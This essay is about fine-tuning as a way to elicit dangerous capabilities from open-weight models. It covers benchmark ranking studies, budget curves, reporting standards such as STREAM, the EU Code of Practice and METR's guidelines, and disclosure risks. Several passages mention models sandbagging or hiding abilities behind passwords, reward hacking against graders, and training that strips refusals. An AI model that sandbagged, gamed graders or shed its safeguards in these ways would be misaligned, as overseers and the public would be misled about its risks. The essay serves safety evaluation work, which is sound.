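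Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. For each of the 1,464 combinations, they tried three learning rates, chose the best checkpoint on a validation set and measured its score on a separate test set. They then measured how consistently different benchmarks ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

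Without the training, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With it, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking after equal training reflects a model's general potential. In support of this, they found that base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any fine-tuning usually ranked higher afterwards.

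This may help an evaluator who can't build every variant. If model A beats model B after equal training on one task, it will probably also do so on a related one. But the experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and this exclusion may have made the agreement look better. An evaluator also can't tell from a ranking whether the top model is dangerous, and still needs its actual score.

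Equal training with SFT also requires choosing which data to use. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, although the method and number of examples stayed the same.

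Wang and Heckel therefore used RL instead. They first trained each model on a single example with a known answer to teach it the format. They then trained it on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. Changing the single example changed the result by less than one point. Training on the test questions could have inflated the scores, but when the researchers trained on only half of the questions, the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

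They used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of these versions averaged 27 points above the base model's, though some of that difference may have come from how the various papers ran their tests. After every model had received the same extra training, the difference almost vanished. But a version trained on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, which fits other evidence that good demonstrations can teach a model something new.

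Giving the new and older models the same training can considerably change an evaluator's estimate of how much risk a release adds. Suppose a new open model scores 52% on a dangerous task after fine-tuning, and an older public model scores 40% without it. The new model seems to add 12 points. If the older model reaches 50% after the same training, the release adds only 2 points.

"The same training" can mean the same recipe or the same budget, though. A recipe designed for one model may suit another badly, just as solved examples in the prompt helped one sandbagging model and harmed another. The fairer comparison gives each model the same budget and lets the evaluator use it on whatever works best for that model. Wallace and colleagues said they didn't have the capacity to train every comparison model. Training only the strongest rival, or running a small version of the training on all the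 comparison models, would have taken fewer resources.

### Spending a limited budget

An evaluator with a budget for ten training runs has to decide which ones to do. Putting most of the budget into the strongest attempt, as OpenAI did, makes sense when the aim is to estimate what the best-equipped attacker could achieve. But a single mistake, such as unsuitable data or a bad learning rate, can then spoil the whole estimate. Trying several methods protects against this but leaves less of the budget for each.

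The runs should differ in ways that could change the result. Given the 16-point spread between datasets in Wang and Heckel's experiment, trying a second source of training data is probably more useful than trying a third learning rate. In the gpt-oss study, adding a browser made a large difference in biology and almost none in cybersecurity, so it makes sense to test each set of tools on a small scale before long training with it. A second team that chooses its own methods can also help, because people who work together tend to overlook the same possibilities.

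Whichever runs the evaluator chooses, plotting the score against the budget is more informative than reporting only the final score. The evaluator records the best score at each level of spending, preferably with levels that grow tenfold or at least double, and carries the best score forward if a longer run does worse. Here is an invented example:

| Spent on training | SFT | RL | Best variant within the budget |
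|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 34% | 21% | 34% |
| $10,000 | 42% | 24% | 42% |
| $100,000 | 44% | 41% | 44% |
| $1 million | 43% | 52% | 52% |

An evaluator who stopped at $10,000 would have dropped RL, and one who stopped at $100,000 would have thought the model's performance was levelling off, although only SFT had levelled off. Choosing a method from cheap trial runs is therefore risky, and it is better to keep at least two methods going until late in the search.

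The budget should also include spending on the test, because an attacker with $1 million can divide it between training and running the model many times, and the best division depends on the task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute report cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), states in its subtitle that increased evaluation budgets reveal higher success rates. A curve for training alone could look flat even when longer or repeated attempts would still raise the score.

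The curve can also help a developer set a safety margin. Suppose the developer considers a score of 60% on the test in the table unacceptable. The best variant scores 52%, but the last tenfold increase in spending added 8 points, and another with the same effect would bring the score to 60%. A developer who wants protection against attackers with ten times the budget should therefore treat 52% as already too high. The margin should also allow for future progress, because public weights stay public while computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. A variant that costs $10 million today may cost much less in a few years.

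Tse and colleagues recommend such a margin for a related reason. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use and block some of the harm, so a hosted model can safely be more capable than an open one. They conclude that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured score. In their framework, how much lower is a judgement that depends on who might use the model, where they might use it and how well society could cope with the harm.

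### Why no search finds the upper limit

Even the most careful search gives only a lower bound on C(B). Attacks on a model's weights usually bring the estimate closer to the worst case, but they approach it from below. Tse and colleagues say these attacks provide "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests, which is, strictly speaking, wrong. Casper and colleagues say that testing every attack would take too much computing to be practical, and that safeguards that survive some attacks have failed against others.

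Random sampling can't rule out a dangerous variant either. Suppose an evaluator draws 60 variants at random from a very large collection, measures each one accurately, and finds that none reaches the danger threshold. The evaluator can then conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the variants in the collection reach it. This offers little reassurance because attackers won't choose at random. They will look for the best variant and need to find only one, and 5% of a large collection is still many variants. The calculation also doesn't cover methods outside the collection, including those not yet invented.

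Searching is still useful because each serious attempt that fails makes it less likely that an easy method exists, especially if the attempts differ from one another and a control shows that they work on other models. The evidence is strongest for attackers with less money and skill than the evaluator, because they would have to find an easy method that a better-equipped team had missed. This can happen, and it becomes more likely when thousands of people work on the same weights for years, but missed easy methods are a narrower concern than the full range of possible variants.

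A long plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, as the late success with the invented programming notation showed. The evaluator can look for signs of progress that the score doesn't measure. For example, in the simulated networks where every model scored zero, counting the attack steps each variant completed might have shown whether training was bringing gpt-oss closer to success.

Without finding the limit, a developer can also argue that releasing a new open model adds little if the same training would make an existing one just as capable. This argument requires giving both models the same training, which the gpt-oss comparison did not do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of open models could still reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the one before. Developers therefore need a threshold for the tuned model's own score as well as for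 its lead over other models.

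## What an evaluation report should say about fine-tuning

People outside a company usually learn about its elicitation training from a system card (also called a model card or model report), where the developer describes a new model and its safety tests. If the developer writes only that it fine-tuned the model, a low score is hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on whether the developer trained the model to stop refusing, ran SFT on sixteen transcripts from a weaker model, or spent months on RL in which the model had a web browser.

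### What developers have disclosed

Greenblatt and colleagues question how much one can conclude from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because the demonstrations came from an earlier, weaker Claude. The tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Choosing an earlier checkpoint from the fine-tuning run would hardly have helped. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from models of middling ability, an earlier checkpoint was more accurate than the final one only in mathematics with Llama-7B as the demonstrator, and only slightly.

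Given this criticism, readers need to know how well the demonstrator performed, not just that Claude 3 was fine-tuned. Suppose the earlier Claude solved 30% of the tasks. If Claude 3 solved 33% after training on the earlier model's transcripts, the demonstrations may have limited its score. If it solved 70%, it clearly outperformed the demonstrator, whose weakness then matters much less. The criticism doesn't show that Claude 3 was more dangerous than Anthropic thought.

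In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic has since reported that it re-tests its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it also reported running CBRN tests on "helpful-only" variants, which comply with requests the released model would refuse.

That information comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025. For Claude, it also lists tools, extra thinking time, and prompts that Anthropic had revised after studying the model's failures, but not training on demonstrations of the test tasks. A summary can leave things out, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic had abandoned the method it used for Claude 3.

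OpenAI reported using custom training, including helpful-only variants, in its evaluations of GPT-5. But according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI didn't specify in the system card which evaluations used it, so a reader who sees a low score on one test can't tell whether OpenAI had first removed the model's refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind described the tools and prompts it used and how many attempts the model had (10 to 50 in the cybersecurity tests). The institute lists no fine-tuned variants for that model.

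The institute's entry on elicitation is "Not Mentioned" for the other five models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 have open weights, so disclosure was poorest for some of the models that anyone can fine-tune. All eight models date from 2025, and later system cards may contain more.

### What to report

With the following eleven items, a reader can interpret most fine-tuned scores.

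| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The score may belong to a model quite different from the released one |
| Method and algorithm | Readers can't tell whether to blame a failure on poor demonstrations or on a lack of successful attempts |
| Source and quality of demonstrations | A limit set by a weak demonstrator looks like the model's own limit |
| Grader | Reward hacking looks like progress |
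| Amount of data and compute | Readers can't compare the evaluator's effort with an attacker's |
| Number of variants tried | Readers can't judge how widely the evaluator searched, or how much luck could have raised the best score |
| Selection rule | The developer could report whichever variant suits it |
| Separation of training and test items | Remembered answers count as skill |
| Prompted baseline | A poor prompt exaggerates the uplift, and damage from training looks like inability |
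| Refusal rates before and after | Unwillingness looks like inability, and the end of refusals looks like new skill |
| Scores on untrained tasks | Readers can't see whether training damaged the model |

A report should name the starting checkpoint and say how it differs from the released model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state whether the version they tested is identical to the one they released. If they tested only other versions, they should also estimate the difference in capability. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes outscored the same models without them, which suggests that training a model to stop refusing can lower its performance. Developers should therefore report scores for both the helpful-only variant and the model with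 safeguards. Even a small difference between versions can make scores hard to compare. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and warn that their scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the release version.

An RL run may use one grader to score training attempts and another to score the final test, and the report should describe both. When a language model grades the test, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the model, state whether they fine-tuned it, and report how closely its grades match those of human experts or another grader. Their sample text gives a correlation of about 0.8 with three experts on a tenth of the answers. That figure would be useful for a test grader, but a training grader needs a stricter check, such as the share of high-scoring answers from the final checkpoint that independent graders reject.

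The selection rule matters because developers have an interest in the outcome. They want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to overfit particular benchmarks. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score suits developers better. In its example elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends that an evaluator with several fine-tuned versions either run them all and use the one that performs best, or run some of them and justify the choice. METR also treats it as evidence of gaming if the score is significantly lower after the evaluator removes or repeats runs. The report can address this concern by stating how many runs the evaluator dropped, why, and what the score would have been with them.

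The report should also give the test conditions, including the tools and the number of attempts per task, because these can affect the score as much as training does. Using more computation during testing doesn't always help, however. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer questions from two biology tests and took the most common answer, the scores didn't improve. The report should include such failures so that readers know which methods the evaluator has already tried.

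None of this needs much space. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. They count only information in the report itself, so that readers don't have to piece the evidence together from separate papers.

### Two invented entries

The entries below are invented. They describe the same imaginary open-weight model, which the developer tested on capture-the-flag exercises.

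| Item | Invented entry A: SFT | Invented entry B: RL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Helpful-only version of the released model | Same |
| Method | SFT on all weights | GRPO with 16 attempts per group |
| Demonstrations or grader | 64 successful transcripts from the developer's previous model, which scores 47% on the final test | A program that checks the retrieved string; reviewers found no cheating in 50 successful attempts |
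| Data and compute | 8 passes through the transcripts; 30 processor-hours | 102,400 attempts at 300 exercises; 2,500 processor-hours |
| Variants tried | 12 | 2 |
| Selection rule | Highest score on 100 validation exercises | Same |
| Final test | 200 exercises written after the model's training data ended, which played no part in any choice | Same |
| Prompted baseline | 36% with the best of 20 prompts (released version: 31%) | Same |
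| Refusals on the final test | Released version 14%, helpful-only version 1%, after SFT 1% | After RL 1% |
| Score after training | 48% | 37% |
| General coding test | 71% before, 63% after | 71% before, 71% after |
| First attempts at the 300 training exercises | Not applicable | 96 solved in all 16 attempts, 21 in some, 183 in none |

In entry A, SFT raised the score by 12 points. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the errors in the two scores are independent, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The developer could have claimed a 17-point gain over the released version, but 5 of those points came from removing refusals before SFT.

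The final score of 48% is almost the same as the demonstrator's 47%. As with Claude 3, the model may have learned to match its demonstrator when it could have done better. The lower coding score also suggests that training did some damage and that a gentler run might have scored higher. The reader can conclude that someone with 64 good transcripts and 30 processor-hours can get the model to solve about 48% of such exercises, give or take 7 points because of the test's size. The entry isn't evidence that the model can't reach 60%. If the entry left out the demonstrator's score, readers would be much more likely to mistake 48% for the model's limit.

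Entry B is a null result, even though the developer used more than 80 times as much compute as in entry A. The rise from 36% to 37% is a difference of two exercises. If the report included only entry B, a reader might conclude that the model was close to its limit, but entry A shows that it wasn't.

The last row shows why the run failed. RL had something to learn from in only 21 of the 300 exercises (7%), because all attempts at each of the others earned equal scores. The run made about 340 attempts at each exercise. If an exercise was never solved and training barely changed how the model approached it, the model's success rate on it is probably below 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Entry B therefore supports the claim that someone using this prompt without demonstrations will rarely get the model to solve those exercises, even in hundreds of attempts, but it is weak evidence about what the model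 could do after better training.

The null result would be much stronger if the developer had started RL from the SFT variant in entry A, 120 of the 300 exercises had produced a mixture of successes and failures, and the same code had recovered the hidden ability of a password-locked model. If the score had still stayed at 48%, it would be reasonable to think that raising it would take much more effort or a different approach. Yet the developer could describe both this run and the one in entry B as "RL brought no improvement".

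SFT can also produce a null result. If the score in entry A had stayed at 36%, the reader would first want to know whether the model had learned to imitate the transcripts at all. Redwood Research mentions that training might not converge on models with deeply recurrent architectures, which pass their internal results back through themselves many times. The report should therefore include the loss on the demonstrations before and after training. If the loss hardly fell, the training failed, and the reader can learn little about the model from the result. If the loss fell a lot but the score didn't rise, the model may have memorised the transcripts, or the transcripts may not have contained what it needed.

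### What the official and voluntary rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) comes closest to a legal requirement. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 commits the companies that sign the Code to state-of-the-art elicitation that will "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix gives "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering" as examples of how to do this, along with changes to tools and computing. It doesn't make fine-tuning compulsory in every evaluation, but signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. For a model with open weights, that arguably requires fine-tuning.

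Signatories must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe "how the model was elicited", how the developer scored the evaluations, and how the scores compare across versions of the model. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A separate measure requires the developer to describe how it trained the model itself. Neither measure requires the developer to state whether elicitation used SFT or RL, how many variants it tried, or how it chose among them. The AI Office can request a detailed description of the evaluations and their strategies, but without such a request, a single sentence about fine-tuning might seem sufficient.

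Other parts of the Code make good elicitation easier. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. Under the European Commission text, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is ample for many short SFT runs, but perhaps not for a long RL search with control runs. Developers must also update the report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities in a way that undermines their case for releasing it.

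The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, whose obligations are binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways and that the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Meta declined to sign the Code, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), so it isn't committed to the Code's wording on elicitation but must still comply with the Act. The safety chapter applies to few companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

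STREAM is a voluntary standard with 28 criteria. The three on elicitation cover the model versions tested, the safeguards active during testing, and whether the report describes the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". The summary checklist doesn't single out training. Other criteria cover several items in the table above, including the grader, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

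McCaslin and colleagues stress that the total score measures the quality of the reporting, not the evaluation. The developer in the invented example could get full marks for describing entry B honestly, even though the run was a weak test of the model. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. The standard draws on papers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, including one on handling sensitive information.

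METR's guidelines call for "at least basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency." The evaluator improves the model on a set of development tasks and then runs it on separate test tasks. On the test tasks, the evaluator may still correct "spurious" failures, such as ethical refusals and software bugs, because a small amount of training or a simple repair would remove them. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still count against the model.

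METR wants evaluators to read every test run that scored below the maximum and describe in the final report why the model failed. It doesn't list the training method among the required contents. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The invented developer couldn't honestly declare this on the basis of entry B, because entry A shows an easy way to gain another 11 points. Ideally, another team would later test the declaration by trying to improve the score. These recommendations are non-binding, and METR describes them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

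### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A developer may object that a detailed account of successful fine-tuning would help people misuse the model. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but not all of them. Readers need the method and the budget to interpret the score, whereas an attacker would benefit most from the training data and the exact recipe. A developer could divide the information like this:

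| Public report | Only for an authority or independent auditor |
|---|---|
| Training method and algorithm | Exact settings and reward design |
| Number and source of demonstrations, and the demonstrator's score | The demonstrations themselves |
| Type of grader and its error rate | The grader's instructions and reference answers |
| Approximate budget | Full accounts of each run |
| Number of variants, selection rule and scores | The tuned weights, if the auditor needs to test them |

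OpenAI's gpt-oss study shows that such a division is practical. Wallace and colleagues described their general method, named the public biology datasets in the training mixture, and described the internal ones in general terms, but they did not release the tuned weights. They considered the risk that their paper would help attackers and concluded that the benefits of openness outweighed it because they had shared only high-level details. "Uncensored" versions of many other open models were already public, so people already knew that training can remove refusals.

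But even high-level details can help an attacker. If a developer reports that $100 of training doubles an open model's score on a dangerous task, people who would have assumed it was too expensive may try it. The developer could publish a budget range instead of an exact figure, or give the figure only to an authority when the finding is especially alarming. The concern is smaller for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, since they couldn't repeat the training without the weights.

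Both STREAM and the EU Code allow developers to divide information in this way. STREAM recommends that a developer omit sensitive details from the public report and give them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. That party then provides a statement for the report, and the developer loses no marks for the omission. For fine-tuning, the statement would be most useful if it confirmed specific facts, such as that no test items were in the training data, that the demonstrator scored 47%, and that the developer hadn't left out a higher-scoring variant.

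Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public version can be a summary, published only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to explain how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. A company could therefore describe its fine-tuning fully to the regulator while telling the public almost nothing about it. Publishing the left-hand column of the table would prevent this without revealing the fine-tuning recipe.

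Confidential disclosure also requires an authority with enough expert staff to examine what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more highly qualified staff, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. Keeping a training recipe confidential protects it from attackers, but if nobody has time to check the recipe, the score that depends on it remains unverified.
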